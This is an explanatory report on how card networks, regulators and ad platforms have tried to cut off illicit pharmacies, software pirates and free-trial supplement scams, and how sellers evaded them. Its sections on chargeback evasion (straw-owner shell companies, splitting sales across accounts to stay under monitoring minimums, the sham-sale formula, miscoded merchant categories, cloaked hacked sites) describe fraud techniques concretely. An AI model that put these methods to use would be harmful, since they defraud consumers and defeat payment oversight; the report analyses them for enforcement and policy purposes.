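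Complaints drove sellers away from their banks. After a complaint, sellers replaced 69 per cent of accounts with one at another bank, compared with 45 per cent without a complaint. They replaced only about one in ten with another account at the same bank, compared with more than a third otherwise. That gap is too wide to be due to chance.

Whether complaints stopped sales is much less certain. Purchases ended for 21 per cent of the accounts with complaints and 18 per cent of the others, which is nearly the same. For pharmacies the share was lower with a complaint, 13 per cent against 18, but the difference would have disappeared if purchases had ended for two more of the 32 accounts with complaints. For software the share was higher with a complaint, 38 per cent against 18, but the numbers of accounts were small, and a difference that large would appear about one time in six even if complaints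 had no effect.

The pharmacies coped partly because they had spare accounts. After a complaint, they replaced 28 per cent of their closed accounts with a known account at another bank, compared with 11 per cent when there had been no complaint. The programme 33Drugs used accounts at four banks between July 2011 and January 2012. Maintaining them all took money and time, but no single bank could halt its sales.

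### Why the software campaign did better

Posts on software sellers' forums are clearer evidence than the table. In late November 2011 a programme called OEMPay told its affiliates that its bank had stopped working and that it was closing while it looked for another. One forum member wrote, "The sun is setting on the OEM era," using the trade's name for pirated software. A week later the same person reported that all the programmes had closed.

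McCoy and colleagues credit one software manufacturer's practice of complaining about every programme that sold pirated software, and complaining again whenever one of them opened a new account. A bank that accepted such a customer could expect trouble within weeks, so even banks that specialised in high-risk merchants had no reason to accept one. Only some of the pharmacies faced complaints, and not every time they opened a new account. As a group, the pharmacies were also larger and more profitable, so they had more to spend on finding banks.

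Coincidence may explain part of the complaints' success. Until November 2011, most of the software programmes used the same four banks, probably through a shared payment provider. That month one of the four, Latvijas Krajbanka, was caught in a Baltic banking crisis unrelated to piracy, so the sellers were short of banks just as the complaints began.

Two programmes selling counterfeit software kept their banks by dropping the complaining manufacturer's products and continuing to sell those of other companies. Only a brand's owner can complain that a site is selling fakes of it, and the other owners had not organised to do so.

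### How the pharmacies adapted, and what it cost them

Tracing a pharmacy's account required a purchase, so the programmes tried to keep test buyers out. Over the two years, fourteen of them held some orders until they had phoned the customer. Others asked for documents. RxCashCow, also known as RxPayouts, began requiring photo identification from new customers in January 2012. Club-first asked for a scan of a prescription for the first time.

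Honest customers disliked this. One RxPayouts affiliate wrote that sales to new customers had fallen to zero, and another said only about 10 per cent of orders were going through. These are forum complaints rather than measurements, but Stefan Savage, one of the researchers, commented on the KrebsOnSecurity article that autumn that RxPayouts had basically shut down.

Some programmes sold only to existing customers. Repeat orders had brought in 27 per cent of GlavMed's revenue and 38 per cent of SpamIt's, so a similar programme that did this would have immediately given up more than 60 per cent of its sales, with no new customers to replace those who left. The programme 4RX stopped offering Visa to visitors from the United States, the source of 75 per cent of orders at GlavMed and SpamIt.

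In 2012 several programmes tried a cheaper response, selling "sildenafil citrate" instead of Viagra in the hope that the trademark owner would have no grounds for complaint. Nobody measured the lost sales, but they may have been large, since Viagra and Cialis made up about 61 per cent of GlavMed's drug orders and few Americans knew the chemical names.

Many programmes, or the payment companies that worked for them, lied about the type of business. In 2010 about 10 per cent of pharmacy payments carried a false merchant category code, such as cosmetics or groceries. After Visa singled out the pharmacy codes as high-risk, that share rose to almost half, and in the last two months of the study it was closer to 70 per cent. Customers never see the code, so this did not reduce sales. But miscoding is a serious breach of the card networks' rules, and a bank that notices it can close the account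 without waiting for a brand owner to complain.

Card laundering, or running one business's payments through an account opened in another's name, carried the same risk. For some weeks in 2011, two pharmacy programmes took payments through an online wallet company. A software seller used a Spanish car rental agency's account. Many banks shut down such arrangements as soon as they discovered them.

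Programmes that could no longer take cards tried Western Union, electronic cheques, cash on delivery, PayPal and Bitcoin. Savage estimated that their sales then fell to about a tenth, because most American shoppers would not use an unfamiliar payment method. He thought buyers with a strong motive, such as people looking for oxycodone, were an exception. Someone buying a dubious diet pill can easily shop elsewhere and is probably more like the typical shopper.

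### What a closed account costs

Suppose a programme sells $1 million of pills a month and its bank holds back 10 per cent of sales for 180 days. After six months, the bank holds about $600,000 of the programme's money. If the account closes and the bank keeps that money, the programme loses three to six months' profit, assuming a margin of 10 to 20 per cent. A new web domain, by contrast, costs about a dollar. GlavMed and SpamIt together spent about $511,000 on domains in the year to April 2010, or 0.8 per cent of their revenue.

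The seller loses the $600,000 only if the account has been open for six months or more. A new account starts with an empty holdback, so if the bank closes the second account after a month, the seller loses $100,000. The average loss from holdbacks therefore can't exceed $100,000 a month, however often the bank closes accounts. A loss of that size would wipe out the profit of a programme with a 10 per cent margin, but only half the profit of one with a 20 per cent margin.

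Savage reported that fees on new pharmacy accounts had roughly doubled. If card processing rose from 10 to 20 per cent of sales, the increase would cost the more profitable programme another $100,000 a month and leave it with no profit either, even before fines and lost trading days. The programme could pass on some of the cost by cutting commissions, as Savage expected, as long as its affiliates had nowhere better to go. But the best affiliates, who brought in most of the sales, could quickly leave for a programme with a working bank.

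For a small seller, the entry price matters more than the holdback. With $20,000 in monthly sales, only $12,000 would be at risk, but *Stress Testing the Booters* (Karami, Park and McCoy, 2015) puts the upfront capital, fees and potential fines for an illicit pharmacy's dedicated merchant account at $25,000 to $50,000. A seller of that size would more likely use a shared account or a service like PayPal, which is quicker to open but can close without warning.

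### Whether the effect lasted

According to NABP, industry experts estimated throughout the following decade that 30,000 to 40,000 illegal online pharmacies were active at any time. Stricter checks by the card networks reduced the pharmacies' access to Visa and Mastercard, and the pharmacies made more use of cryptocurrency, wire transfers and money laundering. Sales could still have fallen a long way while the number of sites stayed the same, because a single pharmacy network may run thousands of sites as spares.

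NABP wants the companies that register domains to suspend these sites in bulk, arguing that a network that loses enough of them can't pay its costs. NABP has some interest in the matter because it runs the registry for ".pharmacy" web addresses. Counting only the cost of replacing domains, the ledgers suggest that GlavMed and SpamIt's domain spending would have had to rise more than twelvefold to use up a 10 per cent margin. Suspensions would also interrupt sales, but a seller with spare sites ready would lose little time.

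Sellers of fake luxury goods adapted by finding banks that were slower to act. In NPR's *How Major Chinese Banks Help Sell Knock Offs* (2016), Damon McCoy, who worked on all of these studies, described more than 300 test purchases for luxury brands. Three Chinese banks handled 97 per cent of them. When Visa passed on complaints, the banks closed the accounts, but the sellers soon reappeared, often with the same web address at the same bank. Visa's fines on the banks ranged from $5,000 to $200,000. Payments were still concentrated in a few banks, as in 2010, but the pressure on those banks was not enough to keep the sellers out.

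Even so, closing one account could affect many websites. According to Inquirer's *Chinese banks a haven for web counterfeits*, the anti-counterfeiting coalition had helped close more than 4,900 payment accounts since 2012, and those accounts had served 200,000 websites, or about 40 each.

The closures also created a market for specialists in evading them. *Bullet-Proof Credit Card Processing* (McCoy 2016) describes "rogue payment facilitators" who sold card processing to counterfeiters. They set up shell companies, opened accounts for their clients and tried to spot test buyers, as McCoy explained in APWG's *New York University Scientists Trace Cybercrime Banking Networks*. A seller with no contacts in banking could now pay for this expertise.

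LegitScript's *Zombie Transaction Launderers* (2023) advises payment companies that find one laundering merchant to look for related accounts, close the whole group, and check new applications for the same names, contact details and internet addresses. LegitScript sells this kind of monitoring, so it has a reason to recommend it, but the advice fits the software case, where the manufacturer pursued every new account.

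The clearest later test of a payment control involved "booters", websites that charge $10 to $300 a month for attacks that knock other people's sites or games offline. Their customers need little skill, and most paid by PayPal. In 2014 Karami and colleagues watched 23 booters for about six weeks, then reported their accounts to PayPal. PayPal began to freeze those accounts and others it found itself.

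The average life of an account fell from about eight days to three. Before the campaign, 70 to 80 per cent of the services could take PayPal on a given day; afterwards, usually 10 to 30 per cent could. Seven of the 23 closed. Most of the others turned to Bitcoin or other methods, and some hid their web address from PayPal or asked customers to request payment details by message, which was harder to monitor but put buyers off. There was no comparison group, but the drop came within a day or two of the first reports, so PayPal's action almost certainly caused it.

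The booter data also suggest how many customers a seller loses by not taking cards or PayPal. At two services that accepted PayPal, 15 and 23 per cent of registered users bought a subscription, compared with under 2 per cent at a third that took only Bitcoin. Publicity about the third service may have attracted curious people who never meant to buy, so the payment method may not explain the whole gap. Still, 42 of the 225 messages to its support desk were requests to pay by PayPal.

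Sellers who use social media today have more ways to take payment. NABP's *Tactics Criminals Use to Sell Drugs Online* describes sellers who find buyers there, move the conversation to an encrypted messaging app and take payment by cryptocurrency or through a peer-to-peer payment app. Savage expected sellers to fail without cards because their customers did not know the alternatives. Payment apps are now familiar, so a seller who loses card processing probably loses fewer customers than in 2012. But a payment app company can freeze a seller's account, as PayPal did, and a buyer who pays in cryptocurrency has no card company to reverse the payment.

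## Free-trial supplement sellers and their merchant accounts, 2009–2026

Many customers of the illegal pharmacies received the pills they wanted and ordered again, but free-trial sellers make money from charges that customers never knowingly accepted. Many of those customers ask their bank to reverse the payment, so the card networks can spot these sellers by counting the reversals, called chargebacks, without making test purchases. Sellers and some payment processors have distorted that count since at least 2009. Most of the evidence comes from allegations in FTC complaints, and many defendants settled before a judge could test them.

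### The offer

The seller advertises a "free" or "risk free" bottle of diet pills or skin cream, and the customer pays only a few dollars for postage. Apex Capital, which sold more than 50 such products from early 2014, charged $4.95, according to the FTC. About two weeks later it charged the same card the full price, roughly $90, then sent and billed for another bottle every month. Lawyers call this a negative option, because the seller treats the customer's silence as consent. Apex put the terms in small print or behind a link, if it disclosed them at all. The FTC alleged that customers who clicked "Complete checkout" also unknowingly joined a second monthly plan, and that some who phoned to cancel waited an hour or more.

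The seller needs the later charges to cover the affiliate's commission. The median commission for keto offers is $80, so a seller who initially collects $4.95 is about $75 out of pocket. The first full charge of $90 puts the seller about $15 ahead, before the cost of the product and postage. The seller makes a real profit only if the customer doesn't notice, or can't cancel, until a second or third charge.

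In April 2011 the FTC asked federal courts to halt ten operations that advertised acai berry diet pills on fake news sites with titles such as "News 6 News Alerts". The sites sent readers to other companies that sold the pills. By 20 April judges had issued injunctions against seven of the ten (Allen, 2011, *Fake News Internet Sites Make Deceptive Claims About Acai Berry Weight Loss*, ABC News). Buyers had paid up to $100.

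The FTC also sued an affiliate network for the first time. The network, Copeac, ran its own fake news sites and recruited other affiliates who did the same. When several of the acai marketers settled in 2012, they paid a total of roughly $500,000, which the FTC described as most of their assets. Affiliates can repay very little even when they give up nearly everything they have, because the merchant collects the monthly charges.

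Sellers were still using the same kind of advert ten years later. According to the FTC's *Complaint for Permanent Injunction, Monetary Judgments, and Other Relief* (2024), a Florida group called Legion Media had taken more than $200 million from consumers since at least 2021, partly by selling diet, skin and cannabidiol products. It paid affiliate networks to advertise on Facebook. One advert claimed that its keto gummies had won the biggest deal in the history of "Shark Tank", a television show on which investors back small businesses. Sellers now also use deepfakes to fake such endorsements.

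### Chargeback thresholds and the MATCH list

A merchant's chargeback rate is the number of chargebacks in a month divided by the number of sales. Visa and Mastercard track the rate for each merchant account, and for most of this period the threshold for action was about 1 per cent. A merchant above it faces closer monitoring, then fines, and may lose the account.

A bank that closes an account for excessive chargebacks, fraud or illegal sales must add the merchant to MATCH (Member Alert to Control High-risk Merchants), a list that Mastercard runs. Banks have to check the list before they open a new account, and an entry stays on it for five years. Another bank may still accept a listed merchant, but few will. A listing makes an account far harder to replace than a closure alone does, because the next bank will find the company and its owners on the list.

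### Straw owners and shell companies

MATCH identifies sellers by name, so a listed seller needs to apply for a merchant account under someone else's name. A straw owner signs the application as the owner of a company that the seller controls. The company is usually a shell with no staff or business, and the seller launders its own card payments through the company's account.

Apex's applications named 13 people as owners, some of them an employee's relatives or neighbours. According to the FTC, these people did no work and received a "commission" of $1,000 a month. Paying all 13 would cost $13,000 a month, which 145 customers paying $90 each would cover.

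Legion Media hired a Nevada company, Reseller Consultants, to find its signers and paid it more than $600,000 between June 2021 and March 2023. The fee depended on how much money passed through the accounts. The shell companies often had three-word names, such as Dydek Whimsy Gardens and Raheeni Sweet Crest, and the first word often began with the same letter as the signer's first name. A processor that compared the applications could have noticed the pattern. The FTC linked these accounts to a separate scam run by the same people, in which victims paid postage for a "prize" such as ear buds and then found further charges on their cards. It did not allege that payments for the diet pills went through these accounts.

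The table shows how many companies and accounts the sellers used. The Target Fulfillment entry is based on a court's findings, and the others are FTC allegations.

| Seller | Main products | Companies and accounts |
|---|---|---|
| iWorks, 2006–2011 | Advice on government grants and making money | 293 accounts in 30 company names |
| Apex Capital, 2014–2018 | Supplements and personal care | At least 32 companies in Wyoming and 37 in the UK |
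| F9 Advertising, 2016–2017 | Skin cream | More than 100 shell companies |
| Target Fulfillment, 2020–2022 | Supplements | A company for each product |
| Legion Media, from 2021 | Diet, skin and cannabidiol products; fake prizes | Hundreds of accounts, for the fake prizes |

iWorks was not mainly a health seller, but it used the same kind of trial offer and hidden monthly charge. The FTC said that F9 Advertising's shell companies let it take in tens of millions of dollars in about 18 months without the card companies or police noticing.

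### Load balancing and sham sales

Extra accounts also help a seller who isn't on MATCH. When iWorks was trading, the card networks' chargeback monitoring programmes covered only accounts with at least 100 transactions a month, as PYMNTS, a trade news site, reported from the FTC's filing. Suppose a seller makes 4,000 sales a month and 3 per cent end in chargebacks. In a single account, those 120 chargebacks would trigger an alert. If the seller divides the sales among 41 accounts, a practice called load balancing, each account has fewer than 100 transactions, so the programmes don't cover it even though its chargeback rate is still about 3 per cent. With 293 accounts, iWorks could have put about 29,000 sales a month through without reaching the minimum in any of them.

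The accounts also needed different names on customers' card statements so that, as one executive put it, "Visa won't connect the dots", but the names had to be similar enough for customers to recognise the charge. Visa's current monitoring programme, which began in 2025, also limits the combined rate of all the merchants at one acquiring bank, so a seller now gains less by splitting sales between accounts there.

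The other method is to add sham sales that nobody will dispute. An account with 3,000 real sales and 90 chargebacks has a chargeback rate of 3 per cent. To lower it to 1 per cent, the seller needs 9,000 total transactions, so it must invent 6,000. In general, a seller with *n* sales and *k* chargebacks needs *k*/*t* − *n* sham sales to reach a threshold *t*.

Sham sales cost little, because the seller pays itself and loses only the fees. If the processor takes 10 per cent plus $2 a transaction, near the top of what high-risk merchants paid around 2012, each $1 sham sale costs $2.10. At that rate, 6,000 of them cost $12,600, less than 5 per cent of the $270,000 that 3,000 sales at $90 bring in. If the threshold were 0.5 per cent, the seller would need 15,000 sham sales costing $31,500, or nearly 12 per cent of revenue. A lower threshold makes evasion more expensive, but it also gives more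 sellers a reason to try it.

Something similar happened with bank debits, which have their own limit on the share that customers report as unauthorised. In September 2015 the association that sets the rules cut the limit from 1 per cent to 0.5 per cent. That same month, according to the FTC's *Complaint for Permanent Injunction and Other Relief* (2021), a sales agent proposed a sham-sales scheme to a client who sold worthless student debt relief. The client would set up a dummy company and bill it, "a thousand times a month if you want to".

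Other sellers added undisputed transactions by making tiny debits from their victims' accounts. Ideal Financial Solutions, which took about $30 at a time from people's accounts without permission, first debited one to three cents and immediately refunded it, according to the FTC blog post *Shell game?*.

Sellers could also pay other companies to help them keep their merchant accounts. From 2013 to 2019, the chargeback-management company Chargebacks911 ran small transactions for its clients under the name "Value Added Promotions", according to the FTC's *Complaint* (2023). The FTC also alleged that Transact Pro, a Latvian payment company, opened at least 50 accounts for Apex in the names of British shell companies and spread Apex's sales among them. Transact Pro also used prepaid gift cards to make thousands of small purchases, according to the law firm Manatt's summary of the case.

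### What the FTC did to the processors

Payment processors are well placed to notice thousands of tiny purchases on prepaid cards, which look very different from ordinary diet pill sales. But a processor earns a share of every sale, so it has a reason to keep a fraudulent seller as long as someone else bears the losses.

The FTC can sue a processor for an unfair practice. A practice is unfair if it causes substantial harm that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that no benefit outweighs. If the seller used telemarketing, the FTC can also invoke a rule against giving substantial help to a deceptive seller, but it must show that the processor knew of the deception or deliberately avoided knowing.

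In 2014 the FTC sued CardFlex, which processed payments for iWorks, over $26 million in unauthorised charges. CardFlex's contract with its bank made it liable for chargeback fines and refunds, which gave it a reason to be careful, but the owner of iWorks, Jeremy Johnson, shifted that risk to himself with a personal guarantee. PYMNTS reported that Johnson told his staff CardFlex would in return open "any account in any name or corp we want".

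In 2015, CardFlex agreed to a court order that barred it from serving merchants that were on MATCH for reasons such as excessive chargebacks, fraud or illegal transactions. The order also required it to investigate high-risk clients whose chargeback rates passed 1 per cent. *Order* (U.S. District Court for the District of Nevada, 2026) found the company, now called Cliq, and two of its executives in contempt.

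Cliq had processed about $53 million for Target Fulfillment, a supplement seller with shell companies that were only weeks old, when the seller admitted to it in March 2021 that it was running sham sales on prepaid cards. Cliq then processed another $36 million. Even with the sham sales, the seller's chargeback rate was above the 1 per cent limit in every month from February 2021 to December 2022. The accounts stayed open because Cliq did not act on these figures.

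Cliq's dealings with Limitless, another supplement seller, show why a listing on MATCH isn't enough either. In January 2021 Cliq's bank, Evolve, demanded that Cliq drop Limitless. Cliq begged Evolve to reconsider, because Limitless and one other client made up a fifth of its business. Limitless went on MATCH in April, and Cliq closed its accounts in May. By July Cliq was sending Evolve applications from a "Wellington Group" controlled by Jas Mathur, who also controlled Limitless. The new accounts' chargeback rate reached 18.4 per cent in December. Cliq processed almost $72 million for Limitless after the listing. In 2023 it left Mathur's name off an application because, as an employee put it, he was "on Match".

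Across the whole business, 168 merchants had passed the order's thresholds, and Cliq failed to investigate 77 of them.

The judge set the sanction at $6.5 million. The FTC had asked for $52.9 million, the amount Target Fulfillment's customers lost. Cliq said its gross revenue from Target Fulfillment was $1.58 million, about 3 per cent of what it processed. At the same rate, it would have earned about $20 million from Limitless and another client, Premier Health, after they went on MATCH. Large clients may pay lower rates, so this estimate is rough, but the sanction may have been smaller than the fees. The judge refused to appoint a receiver to run the company or to ban the two executives from the industry, because she thought the payment might be enough to make them comply.

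Other processors paid similar amounts. Transact Pro paid $3.5 million in 2020 without admitting or denying the charges. Apex's owners had already surrendered assets worth between $3 million and $6 million, according to the FTC. Paddle paid $5 million in 2025 and Nuvei paid $4.85 million in 2026, both over payments for Reimage, a seller of computer repair software. Reimage's chargeback rate was above 1 per cent in 57 of 60 months, according to FTC figures cited in Subscription Insider's *Nuvei to Pay $4.85M to Settle FTC Claims Over Merchant Screening*.

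### The subscription case of June 2026

On 2 June 2026 the FTC sued Genesis Tech, a group whose companies in Cyprus and Delaware sell subscriptions to apps and online courses. The group opened new companies and merchant accounts to avoid monitoring, according to the FTC's *Complaint for Permanent Injunction, Monetary Judgment, and Other Relief* (2026). A US resident headed each Delaware company, which gave the group access to American payment processing. One of the two founders was also the majority shareholder of the payment provider that handled every merchant account and should have been monitoring the group.

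One of the products, Wisey, claimed to diagnose and treat attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD). Its online quiz told everyone that they had at least mild ADHD, even people who reported no symptoms. Customers who chose the one-month plan paid $19.99 and then $59.99 a month for courses that never mentioned ADHD. Wisey took $15.4 million from Americans through PayPal between January 2023 and August 2025. MadMuscles, a fitness app, offered customers a "5-in-1 pack" on a screen that showed no price. The pack was a supplement subscription that cost about $30 to $90 a month.

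Lumi, the group's fashion service, had another way to lower its dispute rate. It told customers who had disputed a charge with PayPal that they would get a refund within 72 hours if they withdrew the dispute. After they withdrew it, Lumi often refused the refund.

Genesis Tech is too large and well organised to count as a low-sophistication actor. PayPal accounts linked to it handled almost $700 million in the year to September 2025. Like iWorks, it still relied on shell companies and fresh accounts. The court issued preliminary injunctions on 20 July but has not decided the case (Subscription Insider, *FTC Subscription Case Puts Payment Processor Risk in Focus*, 2026).

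### AMG Capital and refunds

For decades the FTC went straight to court to seek refunds under section 13(b) of the FTC Act, which allows a judge to issue an injunction. On 22 April 2021, in *AMG Capital Management v. FTC*, the Supreme Court ruled unanimously that the section does not allow a judge to order a defendant to return money. The case concerned Scott Tucker, a payday lender whom the lower courts had ordered to pay about $1.27 billion.

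The FTC can still seek refunds under section 19 of the Act, but only if the seller broke a specific rule or the agency has first won an administrative case. It must sue over a broken rule within three years. Free-trial sellers remain exposed because hidden subscription charges violate the Restore Online Shoppers' Confidence Act of 2010 (ROSCA), and Congress made violating that law equivalent to breaking a rule. The FTC is seeking money from Genesis Tech on this basis. A federal appeals court struck down the agency's broader rule on subscriptions in 2025, but the FTC has continued to sue under ROSCA, as *Free Trial. Auto Renewal. Federal Lawsuit* on the law blog Advertising Law Updates notes.

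A seller who claims that a pill cures cancer, charges once and bills the stated price has probably broken no such rule. The FTC can get an injunction against this seller quickly, but it usually needs years of further proceedings to recover customers' money. Since 2021, the FTC has therefore had better financial remedies against a supplement seller for hiding a monthly charge than for lying about the supplement. The same limit applies to a processor if the FTC can show only that its conduct was unfair. Cliq still had to pay because it had disobeyed a court order, and a court can impose sanctions for that.

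### Operation Choke Point and lawful businesses

The main objection to pressuring banks is that they respond by dropping lawful customers too. A processor loses little by refusing a small merchant. Cliq said it made less than $700,000 in profit on $53 million of payments. At that margin, a supplement seller with $1 million in annual sales would bring in about $13,000 a year in profit. A judgment like the one against Transact Pro would wipe out a year's profit from more than 250 such sellers, so a cautious processor may refuse all supplement sellers rather than pay someone to find the honest ones.

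In 2013 the Department of Justice began Operation Choke Point, sending subpoenas to more than 50 banks and payment processors to find those that handled money for fraudulent merchants. Payday lenders were the best-known target. In 2011 the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which supervises many smaller banks, had published a list of 30 kinds of high-risk merchant that included Ponzi schemes as well as lawful trades such as firearms, tobacco and pharmaceutical sales. Members of Congress and trade groups argued that banks took the list as an instruction and closed the accounts of lawful firms. The FDIC withdrew the list in 2014, and in August 2017 the Department of Justice told Congress that the operation was over. The number of lawful firms that lost accounts is unknown.

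The dispute returned in August 2025, when President Trump signed an executive order on fair access to banking. It directs regulators to remove "reputation risk", the idea that a lawful customer might embarrass the bank, from their guidance. Under the order, banks should base their decisions on "individualized, objective, and risk-based analyses".

Chargeback thresholds fit that standard well. A bank can apply them by counting the customers who dispute a charge, without taking a view on supplements or payday loans. The bank then keeps an honest supplement company with few disputes and drops a dishonest software company with many. The difference in dispute rates can be very large. The debt relief seller in a 2024 case against the processor BlueSnap had a chargeback rate of 30 to 40 per cent in some months, according to the law firm AGG's *BlueSnap*.

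In practice, though, the controls also depend on what the seller sells. Visa singled out pharmacies as high-risk in 2011. The order against Transact Pro, as Manatt described it, bans the company from processing payments for any cosmetic, food, supplement or drug sold with a negative option. That includes honest sellers, such as one offering a monthly vitamin delivery with clear terms.

Chargeback thresholds can also flag honest merchants. Some customers dispute charges they did agree to, and Cliq blamed the pandemic for part of the increase in its clients' chargebacks. Cliq also said that Limitless was on MATCH only because another payment company had run gambling transactions through the wrong account. The judge did not decide whether that was true, because the order did not let Cliq overrule a listing. Cliq would also have had to refuse an honest merchant listed by mistake.

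For health fraud, a more serious weakness is that chargebacks measure only what customers notice. A customer who finds an unexplained $90 charge will probably dispute it, but one who agreed to pay $60 for a useless arthritis pill may wait months for it to work and then blame the disease. A seller who bills honestly for a false cure can therefore keep its chargeback rate well under 1 per cent without using shell companies.

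## Checks on who may advertise: Google's pharmacy adverts and Taiwan's verification law

A seller who avoids chargebacks still has to find buyers, usually by paying an advertising platform. The platform can require advertiser verification, checking the advertiser's identity or licence before it runs the adverts. A seller could get past the newspapers' checks on weight-loss claims by rewriting the advert, but would need a different name or documents to get past this one.

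An identity check establishes who is paying for an advert. This makes a ban harder to evade and gives the police a name, but it does little to stop a fraudster who lives beyond their reach and doesn't mind being identified. A licence check also establishes whether the advertiser may sell the product. Google introduced licence checks for online pharmacies in 2009, and Taiwan made identity checks compulsory on the largest platforms in 2025.

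### Google and the Canadian pharmacies

Google knew by 2003 that it was generally illegal for pharmacies to ship prescription drugs from Canada to the United States, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Google Forfeits $500 Million Generated by Online Ads & Prescription Drug Sales*. It blocked adverts from pharmacies in other countries but kept selling them to Canadian ones. Until 2009 its staff helped some of these pharmacies place better adverts and improve their websites. Many of the pharmacies supplied drugs, including controlled drugs, after an online consultation instead of a proper prescription. Many also sold drugs from third countries, and Canadian regulators did not oversee what they sent to Americans.

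Investigators learned of Google's part in this by chance. The main target of an unrelated fraud inquiry fled to Mexico and began advertising illegal drug sales through AdWords, Google's advertising system. After the Secret Service brought him back, he told investigators how he had used it. They then set up undercover websites and advertised unlawful drug sales through AdWords.

When Google found out about the investigation in 2009, it began requiring online pharmacies to get certification from NABP, the pharmacy regulators' association, before they could advertise. NABP visits the pharmacies it certifies and has strict rules on online consultations. It does not certify Canadian online pharmacies, so they could no longer advertise. Google also hired an outside company to catch pharmacies that exploited flaws in its screening.

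In August 2011 Google agreed to forfeit $500 million and accepted responsibility for improperly helping the pharmacies. In a statement quoted in *Google to settle drug probe for $500 million* (AFP, 2011), it admitted that "it's obvious with hindsight" that it should have refused the adverts. The sum represented Google's revenue from the adverts plus the pharmacies' revenue from American customers, so Google gave up more than it had earned from the adverts. The sanction on the payment processor Cliq, by contrast, may have been smaller than its fees.

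An FDA official said that the investigation had significantly limited rogue pharmacies' advertising to Americans, but the Justice Department's announcement included no figures. Licence checks are also of limited use against health fraud in general. They work for pharmacies, which need a licence, but American sellers of food supplements do not need one.

### Hacked websites

Pharmacies that could no longer buy adverts beside Google's search results could still try to appear in the unpaid results, and many did so through hacked websites. An attacker broke into a site that Google ranked highly, often a university's, and added hidden code. The code gave Google's indexing software the normal page plus links that raised the ranking of the attacker's other sites. It sent anyone who arrived from a Google search for a drug such as Cialis to a pharmacy. Everyone else, including the site's owner, saw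 the normal page, so the owner might not notice the hack for months.

Leontiadis, Moore and Christin tracked these sites between April 2010 and February 2011 for *Measuring and Analyzing Search-Redirection Attacks in the Illicit Online Prescription Drug Trade*. Every day their software ran 218 drug-related searches on Google and visited the top 64 results for each. About a third of the results were hacked sites, more than 7,000 in all, which sent visitors on to a few hundred pharmacies. The number of hacked sites in an average day's results rose from 580 in early May to 895 in late January. Half of the infections lasted more than six weeks, and half of those on university sites lasted about 16 weeks or more. Only nine licensed pharmacies appeared in the results in the first six months.

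The researchers estimated that between 0.3 and 3 per cent of drug searches led to a sale, and that hacked sites generated more drug sales than spam email.

*A Nearly Four-Year Longitudinal Study of Search-Engine Poisoning* (Leontiadis, Moore and Christin, 2014) extended the team's record to September 2013. Hacked sites that redirected visitors made up about 30 per cent of results in late 2010 and nearly 60 per cent in late 2012, then fell by roughly 20 percentage points in 2013. They were the largest category even for searches such as "prozac side effects", where the user probably wasn't trying to buy anything. During those years, Google, website owners and browser makers all took steps that could have reduced the problem.

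| Step | When | What happened to hacked sites in the results |
|---|---|---|
| Google demoted low-quality pages | February 2011 | Their share fell by 2.3 percentage points, then rose by 15.5 points between April and June |
| Google stopped telling websites what a visitor had searched for | October 2011 to March 2012 | Their share rose by 9.9 points |
| Owners cleaned up infected sites faster | 2010 to 2013 | The median infection fell from about 30 days to about 15, but infected sites per 100 results rose from about one to nearly four by late 2012 |
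| Firefox, Safari and Chrome began to hide search terms | July 2012 to January 2013 | Their share levelled off and then fell, while direct links to unlicensed pharmacies became more common |

The timing can't establish that Google's certification rule drove the pharmacies to hackers, though Leontiadis and colleagues describe hacked sites as the alternative for sellers who can't buy search adverts. The data begin in April 2010, some months after Google introduced the rule, so they can't be used to compare the periods before and after it. The hacked sites' share kept growing until late 2012, which a single change in 2009 would not explain on its own. The sharp rise in the spring and summer of 2011 also began before Google agreed to the forfeiture.

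The growth was also partly due to sellers losing interest in spam, because so few recipients bought anything. The pharmacies that had paid for adverts may not have been the ones that paid hackers. Part of the increase after April 2012 may come from better measurement, because the researchers improved their software that month and it could then detect redirects it had previously missed.

Even if the rule pushed sellers towards hacking, it made selling harder. Placing an advert takes a payment card and a few minutes, while breaking into thousands of websites takes skill that most health fraudsters don't have, though they could pay someone who does. About a third of the intermediaries that passed on visitors from hacked sites served more than one pharmacy, and these intermediaries were concentrated on seven hosting networks, which made them possible targets for enforcement. In 2013 one American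 network seems to have shut the intermediaries out, and some moved to a Dutch one.

### What Taiwan's law requires

Taiwan's Fraud Crime Hazard Prevention Act, passed in July 2024, applies to any large platform that shows adverts to people in Taiwan. The first list named Google, Meta, TikTok and LINE, a messaging service. Winkler Partners' *Online Advertising Platforms' Anti-Fraud Liability in Taiwan*, a law firm's guide to the Act, explains what these companies must do:

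- check the identity of whoever places an advert and whoever pays for it, with methods that match the risk;
- disclose who they are, with a shorter form for low-risk advertisers;
- say so when an advert shows a person's likeness made with AI;
- show the official permit number on adverts for drugs and medical devices;
- remove a suspected scam advert within 24 hours of a notice from the authorities, suspend the account for a reasonable period and give the police its details.

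The identity and disclosure rules took effect on 1 January 2025. Acceptable checks range from digital signatures to one-time passwords. A password sent to a phone proves little more than that the advertiser has the phone, so the rules' effectiveness depends largely on how the platform judges risk.

A platform that breaks the rules can be fined NT$200,000 to NT$10 million (about $6,900 to $345,000) and, in serious cases, have access to its service restricted. If it fails to act on a notice, it can also become liable with the advertiser for victims' losses. The law protects platforms from claims by users whose accounts they suspend to comply. American publishers feared in 2003 that screening adverts would get them sued, and this clause removes a similar worry, though it can harm honest advertisers whom a platform suspends by mistake.

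### Why Meta complied

In late 2025 Reuters published a series on internal documents from Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram. The Pulitzer Prizes' *Jeff Horwitz and Engen Tham of Reuters* reprints the series, which won a Pulitzer. In 2023 Taiwan passed a law ordering platforms to verify advertisers of financial products. Meta asked for more time and got it, but did not satisfy the regulators. In 2024 they extended the demand to all advertisers and told Meta it would pay $180,000 for every unverified scam advert. Meta hurried to verify its advertisers after its staff calculated that the fines would exceed its total profits in Taiwan, so that leaving the market would be cheaper than disobeying.

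The actual fines were much smaller. The largest, reported in TRT World's *Taiwan fines Meta with over $512,000 for lacking advertiser transparency* (2025), was for 23 cases of incomplete information about advertisers, or about $22,000 a case. A later fine was for slow removals. Taipei's city government had notified Meta of 1,763 infractions, 77 of which concerned false adverts that the company failed to take down, according to the Taipei Times (2025). The ministry told Reuters that Meta's fines for 2025 came to about $590,000. Meta had estimated that before the law it earned about $342 million a year in Taiwan from adverts that broke its rules, or 18 per cent of its advertising revenue there. Fines this small would hardly have changed Meta's mind, so it probably responded to the threat of a fine for each advert.

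### How far scam adverts fell

Taiwan's digital ministry told Reuters that tighter regulation over the past year had cut investment scam adverts by 96 per cent and impersonation adverts by 94 per cent. In Meta's own tests in places that required verification, including Taiwan and Singapore, scam adverts fell immediately by up to 29 per cent.

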